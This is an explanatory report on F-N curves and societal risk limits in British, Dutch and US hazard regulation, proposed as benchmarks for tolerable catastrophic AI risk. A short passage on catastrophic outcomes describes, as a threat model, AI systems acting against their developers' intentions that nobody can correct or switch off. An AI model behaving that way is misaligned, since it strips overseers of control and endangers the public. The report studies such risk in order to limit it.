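# Societal risk criteria and F-N curves as benchmarks for tolerable catastrophic AI risk

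## How risk to one person and risk to many are measured

Societal risk criteria are numerical limits on how often an accident may kill many people. Regulators apply them to chemical plants in Britain, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, and to dams in the United States and Canada, often alongside a separate limit on the risk to any one person. They draw the limit on an F-N curve, a graph of how often events kill N or more people. More recently, companies and lawmakers have begun to set thresholds for catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The industrial limits are an obvious benchmark for these thresholds because few other institutions have quantified how much risk of mass death is tolerable.

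In everyday speech, "risk" can mean the chance of harm or the harm itself. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 1988 and revised in 1992, gives the example of spectators who call a steeplechaser's jump over a high fence risky. They may mean that a fall would be nasty, however likely or unlikely it is. Regulators consider likelihood and severity together. A figure such as 1 in 10,000 is therefore meaningless without stating what might happen, to whom, and over what period. For example, hang-gliders can't judge their own risk from the statement that hang-gliding kills one Briton in twenty million. *An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life*, a literature survey with a Dutch emphasis, covers about 25 ways of combining probability and consequences. Limits on major hazards mostly use individual risk, societal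 risk and expected deaths per year.

### One person, then many

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a given hazard kills one specified person, real or hypothetical. Analysts calculate it by multiplying the yearly probability of an accident by the chance that the accident, if it happens, kills that person. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* cites an early example of this reasoning that the safety writer De Blois published in 1926. A crane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sudden failure, and a worker stands under its load for ten minutes of a ten-hour day, or one sixtieth of the time, so the chance that the load falls on the worker is 1 in 600,000.

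Estimating individual risk takes more work for a chemical plant or a reactor. Analysts must estimate how often components and operators fail, how much gas or radioactivity each failure would release, where the wind would carry it and whether the person is indoors, and then add up the results for every significant cause. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, explains that Dutch regulators simplify the last steps by assuming an average, unprotected person who never leaves one spot. Individual risk then depends only on location, so planners can draw contours of equal risk around a plant and keep houses and schools outside a chosen contour. Actual residents spend time indoors and away from home, so the figure tends to overstate their risk.

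Individual risk does not reflect how many people share it. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a technical fault that causes a death with probability 1 in 100,000 per year. If 1,000 people buy the car, the fault kills someone about once a century. If 10 million buy it, the fault kills about 100 people a year, although each buyer's risk is the same. Expected deaths per year, which British regulators call potential loss of life, rises with the number of buyers. It is calculated by multiplying each event's frequency by the number of deaths it causes, then summing over all events.

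Expected deaths per year don't distinguish frequent small accidents from rare large ones. An installation that kills one person every hundred years on average has the same expected toll, 0.01 deaths per year, as one that kills a hundred people at once every ten thousand years on average, but few people would regard them as the same problem. Distinguishing them requires a measure of societal risk, which Dutch policy calls group risk: the relation between how often events happen and how many people each kills.

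The Health and Safety Executive originally used "societal risk" to cover more than deaths. Its account of the 1986 Chernobyl accident also includes abandoned land, lost electricity and public fear. It wanted a table listing every kind of harm with its probability, but conceded that nobody could yet turn such a table into a reliable total. An F-N curve is the practical substitute. It covers only deaths, which analysts can count and compare across industries.

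### Building an F-N curve

Suppose a plant stores a toxic gas beside a town, and its engineers have identified three possible accidents: a pipe fire, a tank rupture and a gas cloud that drifts over the houses. The frequencies below are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, and they are higher than a modern plant would be allowed.

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | F: frequency of at least this many deaths | Frequency × deaths |
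|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas cloud | 200 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Tank rupture | 20 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.02 |
| Pipe fire | 3 | 0.01 | 0.0111 | 0.03 |
| Total | | | | 0.07 |

The calculation starts with the deadliest accident and adds the others in turn. Only the gas cloud kills 200 or more people, so F(200) is 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years. The tank rupture and the gas cloud both kill 20 or more, so F(20) is the sum of their frequencies, 0.0011. Adding the pipe fire brings the frequency of accidents with three or more deaths to 0.0111, or about once in 90 years.

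F(N) stays constant between these numbers. For example, the plant has no accident that kills 10 to 19 people, so F(10) equals F(20). The finished curve descends in steps: it is 0.0111 from one death to three, 0.0011 from four to 20, 0.0001 from 21 to 200, and zero above 200.

Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the value by ten. On ordinary axes, the gas cloud would be too close to the bottom of the graph to see. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* builds a curve from two accidents in the same way but starts from probabilities, including the probability of a year with no deaths. Using probabilities instead of frequencies makes little difference for rare accidents. If accidents strike independently, a frequency of 0.0111 per year corresponds to a probability of about 0.01104 that at least one happens in a given year.

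Adding up F(N) for every whole number N from 1 to 200 gives the expected deaths per year. Three values of 0.0111, seventeen of 0.0011 and 180 of 0.0001 make 0.0333 + 0.0187 + 0.018 = 0.07, the same total as in the last column of the table. The totals match because an accident that kills 20 people counts towards every value from F(1) to F(20), so its frequency enters the sum twenty times. On ordinary axes, the area under the curve therefore equals expected deaths per year, but on logarithmic axes this total can't be judged from the area that appears under the curve.

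The engineers can use the same scenarios to calculate individual risk. Suppose the pipe fire cannot reach a resident's house, but the resident would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying in a tank rupture and a 1 in 20 chance of dying in the gas cloud. Weighting these chances by how often each accident is expected gives a yearly risk of death of 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000105, a little over 1 in 10,000. If another thousand people moved into the path of the cloud, this resident's risk would not change, but the F-N curve would extend to higher numbers of deaths.

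A real analysis may use hundreds of scenarios, but it is still an approximation. Analysts rarely know the true distribution of damage, so they work from a finite set of events they have thought of. The curve leaves out any accident that nobody has imagined, and readers cannot tell from the curve that it is missing.

### Drawing a limit

A criterion line is a limit on the same graph, which the hazard's curve should not cross. Its usual formula is

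F(N) = C / N^a

where C sets the height of the line and a sets how fast the permitted frequency falls as deaths rise. Taking logarithms gives log F = log C − a log N, a straight line with slope −a, which is a further reason for the logarithmic axes. At slope −1 an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, and at slope −2 a hundred times rarer. Once the slope is settled, a single pair of values for N and F, the anchor point, fixes the whole line.

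If the anchor point for the invented plant is 10 deaths once in 200 years, a frequency of 0.005 per year, then C is 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 at slope −1 and 0.005 × 10² = 0.5 at slope −2. The engineers need to check only the outer corner of each step in the plant's curve, because the curve is flat between corners while the criterion line keeps falling.

| Deaths, N | The plant's F | Limit at slope −1 | Limit at slope −2 |
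|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0111 | 0.0167 | 0.0556 |
| 20 | 0.0011 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 |
| 200 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 | 0.0000125 |

With the same anchor point, the plant passes at every number of deaths if the slope is −1 but fails if it is −2, because the gas cloud is then eight times too frequent. TU Delft calls a slope of −1 risk neutral and a slope of −2 risk averse, and specialists have long disagreed about which is right. The steeper line is stricter only for accidents with more deaths than the anchor point. At three deaths, it is more than three times as lenient as the other line. The slope therefore matters more the further an accident lies from the anchor point. Some regulators end their lines at a maximum number of deaths or a minimum frequency instead of extending them indefinitely.

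Passing an F-N test is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the result depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the criterion line. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates an objection that Evans and Verlander published in 1997. Suppose one system kills 10 people once in ten years, and another kills 100 people once in a hundred years. Each exactly touches the line F = 1/N. If a regulator treats the two as one system and doubles the limit to 2/N, the combined yearly frequency of accidents with 10 or more deaths is 0.11 against a limit of 0.2. The pair now uses at most 55 percent of its limit, although nothing has become safer. Evans and Verlander concluded that regulators would do better to minimise expected harm. The lines can still be useful as a warning, but the result can depend on where someone draws the boundary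 of the system.

The height of the line must be chosen separately, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Engineers have often based it on the risks of existing works. According to TU Delft, the designers of a petrochemical store on soft ground in Tokyo Bay persuaded the regulator by plotting its risk beside that of other engineering works around the world, assuming that society had found those works safe enough. Griesmeyer and Okrent, two engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubted this kind of inference in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (1981). It assumes that people accepted past risks, knew what they were accepting, and will accept the same risks again, none of which is true in general.

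### Intolerable, tolerable, broadly acceptable

A single line divides hazards into those that pass and those that fail, but British practice adds a middle region. This goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The Executive remarked that this use of "tolerable" was new. Until then, many experts had thought the numbers too difficult for the public.

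The regulator will not allow an intolerable risk in any ordinary circumstances, whatever the benefits of the activity. A broadly acceptable risk is so small compared with the other risks of life that the regulator asks for no further reduction, provided that it stays that small. A risk between these two levels is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means the operator must keep spending on safety until the next improvement would cost grossly more than the benefit it brings. Just below the intolerable region, even a small reduction in risk may justify a large expense, but the duty to spend weakens as the risk gets closer to the broadly acceptable region.

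"Tolerable" therefore means something different from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk in return for some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and expecting it to be reduced when possible. On an F-N graph, two criterion lines, one above the other, can mark the limits of the tolerable region. A hazard just below the upper line is allowed to continue without being judged safe, on the condition that its risk is reduced where possible.

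British regulators still draw on this scheme. The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical hazards, traces its current approach to the three regions of the 1992 text. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now oversees British reactors, makes the tolerability of risk central to its own framework.

### Where the method came from

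The limit line began in nuclear power, where it first applied to releases of radioactive material rather than to deaths. At a 1967 symposium of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the British safety specialist F. R. Farmer presented a paper on where to build reactors. He plotted the frequency of accidents against the amount of radioactive iodine-131 each would release, and drew a line with a slope of −1.5 to separate acceptable accidents from unacceptable ones. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent, later British papers redrew the line with a slope of −1. The same release could kill many more people near a city than on an empty coast, so converting the line into deaths required a separate study of each site. At the same symposium, Adams and Stone, of Britain's state electricity generator, argued for a limit on individual risk alone because they thought estimates of total casualties were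 too uncertain to help in choosing a site.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought graphs of frequency against deaths to a wide public. No American commercial reactor had yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity, so the team had to calculate how likely one was. It used fault trees, diagrams of how small failures combine into a large one. It then plotted the risk from 100 reactors beside the risks from plane crashes, dam failures, earthquakes and meteorites, and found the other hazards about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. These graphs left out cancers that would appear years later. Rasmussen's team left it to society at large to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

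Critics attacked the study's numbers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges, in a later historical page also titled *Reactor Safety Study*, that the summary presented very low probabilities with more confidence than the data supported. In 1977 the Commission set up a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis, which praised the method but harshly criticized parts of its execution.

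Risk studies of chemical plants followed. In 1976, after an inquiry into whether to revoke a planning permission on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, British ministers asked for an investigation of the existing and proposed installations there. The government published the results on 20 June 1978 (Hansard, 1978). The Health and Safety Executive later described the study as a model for risk studies worldwide. In the Netherlands, after the flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, the Dutch began to set the height of dikes by the probability that the sea would reach the top. In the 1970s, faced with plans to bring tankers of liquefied gas into Rotterdam and with houses close to industry, they extended this approach to hazardous substances, drawing heavily on the American reactor study.

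### Catastrophic outcomes from AI

The catastrophes discussed for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, fall into two broad kinds. People might misuse a model, for example to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to mount a cyberattack on power grids or hospitals. People might also lose control of AI systems that act against their developers' intentions and that nobody can correct or switch off. The deaths could range from a few dozen to everyone alive, which would stretch the horizontal axis from the 200 deaths of the invented plant to about eight billion. A loss of control might also kill few people but permanently take the most important decisions out of human hands, and an F-N curve would barely reflect that harm because it counts only deaths.

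## The limit of one in a million per year for one person

Regulators in several countries use a one-in-a-million chance of death per year as a benchmark for individual risk, but for different purposes. In Britain it marks the top of the broadly acceptable region. In the Netherlands it is the highest risk that a hazardous plant may impose on a house or school. The highest risk that Britain tolerates for a member of the public is a hundred times greater, so anyone who uses one in a million as "the industrial limit" in a comparison needs to specify which country's limit they mean.

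### Britain: the edge of the broadly acceptable region

British policy uses three main figures for a person's yearly risk of death. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explained them for nuclear power stations in 1992, and its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to other industries. A risk above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for any large group of workers, and the limit for members of the public is 1 in 10,000. A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. ALARP applies between these levels.

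The limit for workers came from the highest risk that substantial groups in any British industry ordinarily accepted in 1992, about 1 in 1,000 per year. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. The Health and Safety Executive thought the limit for the public should clearly be at least ten times lower, and noted that 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The factor of ten was a judgement, and Michael Barnes, who led the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted 1 in 100,000. The Executive adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, which could achieve it, but kept 1 in 10,000 for large plants in general.

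Few industries come close to the upper limits. In the five years to 2001, accidents killed about 1 in 17,000 construction workers per year, and about 1 in 9,200 workers in coal, oil and gas extraction. HSE conceded that the limits "rarely bite", partly because it had derived them for the activities hardest to control.

The argument for one in a million is that people ignore risks this small. The 1992 text compares it with the risk of electrocution at home, which does not lead people to change their behaviour. In 2001, HSE added a comparison with background mortality. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's risk of death from all causes is about 1 in 100 per year, and an extra one in a million raises it by one part in ten thousand. According to TU Delft, constant exposure to a risk of one in a million per year shortens the average life by about a day. The loss is 117 days at 1 in 10,000 and more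 than three years at 1 in 1,000.

The regulator can still act on a risk below the boundary. Gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 in 1.5 million people per year in Britain in the late 1990s. HSE took enforcement action anyway, because some landlords were endangering their tenants to avoid the cost of simple safety checks.

HSE also uses the figure in British land-use planning. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if the individual risk there exceeds 10 in a million per year, raises no safety objection below one in a million, and examines proposals in between more closely. The planning advice is stricter than the general limit for the public because refusing permission for new houses costs much less than making an existing plant or neighbourhood safer.

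### The Netherlands: a limit at every address

The Dutch government set the maximum risk for one person at one in a million per year in its 1989 policy document *Omgaan met risico's* ("Coping with risks"). According to *Nuchter omgaan met risico's* (2003), a review by RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health and the environment, the limit was based on the principle of equal protection, that nobody should bear a larger share of society's risks merely because they live beside a chemical plant or an airport, or because an illness makes them more sensitive to pollution.

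Dutch planners apply the limit by drawing risk contours around a plant. According to TU Delft, houses and schools must lie outside the one-in-a-million contour. For existing small offices and similar buildings, the limit is 1 in 100,000, with one in a million as an aim.

The government did not manage to give everyone this protection. In 2003 RIVM counted at least 37,000 people whose risk from hazardous substances and aircraft exceeded one in a million, including 14,000 near filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas and 19,000 near airports. The government planned to reduce the risk near the filling stations by 2010, and it wrote a limit of 1 in 100,000 for airports into the new aviation law. RIVM attributed such exceptions to cost, because guaranteeing everyone the same protection can use up money that would save more lives elsewhere.

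When the Dutch first set one in a million per year as an upper limit, they also set a level below which nobody had to reduce the risk further. Van der Schaaf and Smetsers (2020), in *Een verkenning van het begrip verwaarloosbaarheid, toegepast op straling*, a history of the word "negligible" in radiation policy, found that Dutch officials in the 1980s applied the word to a risk of 1 in 100 million per year from a single source. This target proved unrealistic, and the government later abandoned it or applied it less strictly. The British boundary of broad acceptability, one in a million per year, is a hundred times higher than the original Dutch level for negligible risk.

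On paper, the Dutch limit for the public is a hundred times stricter than the British one, but the difference in practice is much smaller. Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared the two systems and found that they led to very similar land use and levels of risk, despite their different legal and political histories. The British duty to keep reducing risk and the planning advice near chemical plants probably explain much of this similarity. Ale also warned that criteria with the same number do not necessarily mean the same thing.

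### Where the figure came from

The usual explanation for the Dutch limit is that an industrial plant may add no more than one percent to the yearly risk of death in the age group least likely to die, children of about 10 to 14. In rich countries in the 1980s, that risk was about 1 in 10,000, which makes the limit one in a million. British statistics give a similar result. HSE lists a death rate of 1 in 8,696 for girls aged 5 to 14 in 1999, and one percent of that is 1.15 in a million.

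This agreement does not prove that Dutch officials reasoned that way, and there are other explanations. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* reports that some writers traced the figure to natural hazards such as floods and lightning, on the principle that industry should be no more dangerous than nature. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought the figure's value was largely symbolic. Buschmann, a Dutch author, proposed a different figure in 1972, treating one in ten million as negligible. This was the accepted yearly probability of a coastal flood, 1 in 10,000, multiplied by the 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood would kill a given inhabitant.

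The Dutch government derived the limit differently for radiation. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Principles of radiation protection* (1994) describes a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for all radiation sources together, from which the government derived one in a million for a single source. This distinction matters for any such limit, because a person exposed to ten sources, each exactly at the limit, faces ten times the risk.

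The period a risk limit covers also matters. The Food Safety Council in the United States used one in a million as a "near-zero" risk for lifetime exposure to a substance. Spread over 70 years, that is about 1 in 70 million per year.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals relative to background risk. In a 1986 policy statement, it asked that reactor accidents add no more than 0.1 percent to the average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents, and that nuclear power add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Americans' yearly risk was then about 5 in 10,000 for fatal accidents and 2 in 1,000 for fatal cancer, so the goals are about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. The Commission uses them mainly to judge whether its regulations are strict enough.

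| Figure | Background risk per year | Share of background | Result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| British broadly acceptable boundary | All causes, averaged over a lifetime: 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 1 in 1 million |
| Dutch limit, on the usual account | All causes, children: 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| US goal for prompt deaths | Accidents: 5 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 2 million |
| US goal for cancer deaths | Cancer: 2 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |

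The results are close together, but this supports the figure less than it may seem to, because each result depends on a choice of background risk and a choice of share, and neither choice can be settled by mortality statistics. For example, one percent of the British background risk would be 1 in 10,000, which is the British limit of tolerability for the public. RIVM acknowledged that any guaranteed level of protection is arbitrary by definition.

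### Two worlds with the same individual risk

All these figures measure one person's chance of death, regardless of what happens to everyone else. Two hypothetical worlds, each with 8.3 billion people, show what this leaves out. In World A, 8,300 people die each year in unrelated accidents that each kill one person, and everyone is equally likely to be a victim. World B has none of these accidents, but each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that a single event kills everyone.

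In World A, a person's yearly risk is 8,300 divided by 8.3 billion, or one in a million. In World B it is one in a million by definition. Expected deaths are also the same, because World B's one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing 8.3 billion people comes to 8,300 expected deaths per year. The loss of life expectancy is about a day in both worlds. Both are at the Dutch limit and at the edge of Britain's broadly acceptable region, so a regulator who looked only at individual risk would have to treat them alike.

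Their histories would be very different. If the accidents in World A are independent, its yearly toll will almost always fall between 8,000 and 8,600. Over a century it will lose about 830,000 people to them, and new generations will replace the dead. World B will probably lose nobody in that time. But the probability that its catastrophe happens at least once in a hundred years is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100 ≈ 0.0001

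or about 1 in 10,000, assuming that the yearly risk stays constant. If it happens, nobody is left.

The two worlds have different F-N curves. World A's curve starts at 8,300 accidents per year for one or more deaths and drops to zero for two or more. World B's curve is flat at one in a million per year from one death to 8.3 billion. The sum of F(N) over every N equals the expected deaths per year, which is 8,300 in both worlds.

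Looser individual limits allow a much larger risk of extinction. If the yearly risk in both worlds rises to 1 in 10,000, the most that Britain tolerates for a member of the public, World A loses 830,000 people per year and World B has about a 1 percent chance of ending within a century. At the limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 per year, that chance is about 9.5 percent. The British regulators never meant their figures to cover such an event, and they treat accidents with many deaths separately. Proposals to set a specific limit on extinction risk would go further.

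Individual limits protect people from bearing far more than their share of a risk, which a count of expected deaths cannot do. Suppose World A's 8,300 yearly deaths all occurred among 8.3 million people who lived beside factories. Expected deaths would not change, but each of these residents would face a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the British limit for the public and a thousand times the Dutch one. An individual limit would rule out this concentration of risk, but it does not restrict how many people could die at once.

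### Why the limit does not shrink as more people are exposed

It is a mistake to tighten the individual limit in proportion to the number of people exposed. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, list this among the common errors they have met as consultants to hazardous industries. For example, a company decides that a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is tolerable for one person, then concludes that the limit must be one in a million if ten people are exposed. But each person's risk is the same regardless of how many others are exposed. The individual limit is meant to protect each of them, and it already does so at 1 in 100,000.

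The consultants often find this mistake in layer of protection analysis, which engineers use to work out how reliable an automatic safety system must be. The mistake can be expensive, because a target that is ten times too strict can force a company to install a much more reliable system than it needs. Stanley and colleagues also list the opposite mistake, which is more dangerous because a company that applies an individual limit to an accident that could kill many people ends up with too little protection.

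Engineers can also confuse the frequency of a fatal accident with the risk to each person. Suppose an accident happens once in 1,000 years and kills one of the five operators on duty, each equally likely to be the victim. If the same five people were always on duty, the yearly risk to each would be 1 in 5,000.

The worry behind the mistaken repair is reasonable, because more people in harm's way can mean more deaths. A limit on societal risk addresses that worry directly. At slope −1, a criterion line divides the permitted frequency of an accident by the number of people the accident kills. The number exposed can be far larger. In World A, 8.3 billion people are exposed and no accident kills more than one of them. Dividing one in a million by 8.3 billion would give each person a limit of about 1 in 8 quadrillion per year, which would allow World A one accidental death every million years.

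## British and Dutch limits on accidents that kill many people

Britain and the Netherlands both have a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. The British criterion is a single point, 50 deaths once in 5,000 years. The Dutch criterion is a line that starts at 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and falls steeply from there. On paper, the Dutch line is 500 times stricter at 50 deaths, and the gap widens as the number of deaths rises. Neither criterion has been strictly binding, because British policy was not to enforce the British criterion by itself and Dutch councils could approve plans that exceeded the Dutch one.

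### Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years

In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE proposed in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. A site at this limit has about a 1 percent chance of such an accident in 50 years. HSE meant the limit for cases where there is some choice about accepting the hazard, such as whether to let a chemical works keep operating next to a housing estate.

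HSE based its general limit on the level of risk that remained at the Canvey Island installations after improvements. Parliament had discussed the reports on the installations, and ministers had judged the remaining risk just tolerable. An official advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous substances.

A precedent like this has one advantage over a number chosen by engineers, because ministers knew what risk they were accepting and Parliament could question them about it. But Griesmeyer and Okrent's objection to deriving limits from past risks still partly applies. The people who judged the Canvey risk tolerable didn't have to live beside the installations. Many of the installations also already existed, and ministers may tolerate a higher risk from existing plants than they would have chosen for an empty site.

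The limit applies to a single major industrial activity. HSE defined this as an activity whose risk is assessed as a whole, such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. This makes it harder for a company to pass by having small parts of its site assessed separately. The limit does not cover the combined risk from neighbouring companies. If ten companies each ran a plant exactly at the limit around the same town, accidents with 50 or more deaths would happen there once in 500 years on average, although every plant would pass. Canvey Island had several installations, so HSE appears to have allowed each activity a risk that ministers had tolerated from a whole industrial area.

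HSE wrote that F-N curves had drawbacks but had proved helpful "in the absence of much else". The curves count every death equally, and HSE knew of no agreed way to give extra weight to the death of a child, to a dreaded cause such as cancer, or to the fear of irreversible harm to future generations. HSE also warned that the criterion applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI model that millions of people use in different countries has even less in common with a chemical works than a dam does, so the warning applies to it at least as strongly.

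### What operators must do below the limit

An operator whose plant meets the limit must still reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive treats that phrase and ALARP as the same test. The courts had already interpreted the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949).

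In its guidance for inspectors of major chemical hazards, the Executive reduced the test to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator answers the first by going through the site systematically and listing possible safety measures. The Executive expected to see at least one measure on the list in most cases. The second question puts the burden of proof on the operator, who must adopt any measure that looks reasonable on engineering grounds unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

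Gross disproportion can be expressed as the ratio of a measure's cost to the value of the harm it prevents. British officials valued the prevention of one statistical death, meaning one expected death, at about £1.65 million in 2008. For example, a measure prevents one statistical death if it reduces the risk of death by 1 in 1,000 for each of 1,000 people. A limiting ratio of 1 would require the operator to spend only as much as the benefit was worth. The Health and Safety Executive treated this as the minimum in the tolerable region, because a lower ratio would be biased against safety. It wanted the ratio to rise with the risk and mentioned a suggested maximum of 10, but conceded that it was unclear how the ratio should rise between 1 and 10.

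This ratio can decide whether the operator of the invented plant from the first section must buy a stronger tank. The current tank ruptures once in 1,000 years and kills 20 people, which makes 0.02 expected deaths per year. A stronger tank that halved the frequency would prevent 0.01 deaths per year, or 0.3 deaths over 30 years. At £1.65 million per death, the benefit is £495,000, ignoring any discount for later years. The operator must buy the tank if it costs up to £495,000 with a ratio of 1, or up to £4.95 million with a ratio of 10. If the tank costs £2 million, the law requires it only with the higher ratio.

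Besides saving lives, the benefit can include things such as avoiding clean-up costs, damage to the plant and higher insurance premiums. Inspectors could also demand a higher ratio if there were a hospital, or many children or elderly people, nearby, because these groups are harder to evacuate and may be more vulnerable to a toxic gas.

Above the limit of tolerability, this calculation no longer applies, and the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. In the broadly acceptable region, the operator usually only needs to follow established good practice, but should still consider obvious and cheap measures.

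HSE expects operators to follow good practice before anyone calculates a ratio, whatever their estimated risk. Good practice means the precautions in regulations, official codes and industry standards, and in HSE's experience it controls the risk adequately in most cases. It may not exist yet for hazards that are new or not well studied. HSE then has to look for other ways to reduce the risk and judge whether they are sufficient. Estimates of risk therefore matter most for these hazards, although there is the least experience to base them on.

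### About 50 sites above the British limit

From 1999, the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations required operators of the most hazardous sites to report how likely a major accident was, how far its effects might reach and how many people it could affect. HSE used these reports to estimate societal risk around all the sites the regulations covered. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use* (O'Donnell, 2009), a paper from HSE's hazardous installations directorate, reports that about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded the criterion. The paper describes the estimates in terms of people harmed, while the 2001 criterion counts deaths, so fewer sites may have exceeded the original limit.

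The estimates are also cautious. HSE must assume that a site holds the full quantity of each hazardous substance that its planning consent allows, even if the operator stores much less. For land-use planning, HSE generally uses failure rates typical of the industry instead of site-specific data. Some of the 50 might therefore have passed a more detailed assessment.

Even so, a limit for each site can allow a large risk in the country as a whole. Fifty sites exactly at the limit would together produce one accident with 50 or more deaths every hundred years on average, and sites above the limit would produce more. If all 1,400 sites were exactly at the limit, they would all comply, but such accidents would happen about every three and a half years, and few governments would survive many of them. The criterion keeps the national risk tolerable only because most sites are far below it.

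In the 2001 scheme, an operator with an intolerable risk would have to reduce it or stop the activity. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance for inspectors was more lenient about societal risk. Its policy was not to enforce reductions in "purely societally based" risks, where one accident could kill many people but no individual faces too high a risk. Operators were to adopt measures of low or reasonable cost voluntarily. Larger improvements could wait until old equipment reached the end of its useful life and could be replaced with something safer. In the guidance, the Executive also called the highest region of societal risk "uncomfortably high" instead of intolerable.

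HSE has since withdrawn this guidance, so it is evidence only of how the regulator used the criterion at the time. But it fits with other signs that HSE rarely treated the number as a prohibition. HSE's examples of activities that the law bans as intolerable were making a carcinogenic chemical, using certain lead glazes in pottery, and employing young people in some work with lead. They did not include any plant that might kill too many people in one accident.

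Inspectors used the criterion mainly to decide how closely to examine a site. The nearer its societal risk was to the limit, the more detailed an analysis they expected from the operator. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) developed quick methods for this purpose because a full risk analysis takes a lot of time and expertise. One starts from the largest number of people an accident could kill and the frequency of that accident. HSE told inspectors to treat the results as a rough indication because the inputs could be very uncertain.

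Another gap was in planning, where HSE's advice on a proposed housing estate took account of how many people would live there but ignored the people already living near the plant. A town could therefore grow towards a plant one estate at a time, and each estate would pass even though the possible death toll was rising. After a public consultation in 2007, HSE began to test ways of including societal risk in planning decisions. The investigation of the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot supported this work. O'Donnell describes trials in three local authority areas with seven hazardous sites. One possible scheme used three criterion lines to divide the F-N graph into four regions, from broadly acceptable to "serious concern or intolerable". HSE would advise firmly against building near a plant whose curve was well above the highest line. At the time, eight years after HSE had published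 its own societal risk criteria, Britain still had none that were widely agreed.

### The Dutch line

The Dutch line has the formula

F(N) = 0.001 / N²

for each hazardous establishment. It permits accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years and accidents with 100 or more once in 10 million years. The government first developed it for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), according to Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy. These stations had become a public issue in the 1970s, when more cars began to run on the gas. The government later applied the same line to all establishments covered by the European rules on major accident hazards, which take their name from Seveso, the Italian town where a plant released dioxin in 1976.

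As a result, a filling station and a large chemical complex had to stay below the same line. Jongejan thinks this confuses two purposes. Limits on individual risk are about fairness, so it makes sense for them to be the same for everyone, but limits on societal risk are about how much safety is worth paying for, which depends on what safety costs. If a filling station can reduce its risk cheaply and a chemical complex can't, Jongejan would set different limits for them. This is a good objection if the line is the only control on societal risk. It is weaker in Britain, where the criterion marks only the upper end of the tolerable region and the ALARP test compares costs and benefits below it.

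The 1989 policy that set the Dutch individual limit also laid the foundations for the limits on group risk. A 2004 decree made the individual limit binding, while the line for group risk remained an "orientation value". Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing by Dutch safety experts for local officials, contrasts the binding standard with this softer value, which left municipalities some freedom. A council could approve new housing near a plant even if the group risk exceeded the line, but it had to weigh that risk and justify its decision.

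Under a definition in the Dutch government gazette, the Staatscourant (2002), group risk covers the yearly probabilities that an accident kills at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people within reach of the establishment. Accidents that killed fewer than 10 people did not count, so protection against them depended on the individual limit.

In 2000, a fireworks depot exploded in the eastern Dutch city of Enschede and killed 22 people. The Dutch line permits an accident with at least that many deaths at a single establishment about once in 484,000 years. One explosion cannot show whether the depot had exceeded the line, because a rare accident can happen at a site that complies. But Jongejan recalls that people were amazed and outraged to find such a business in a densely populated area. Residents may be unaware of a risk that officials have formally assessed.

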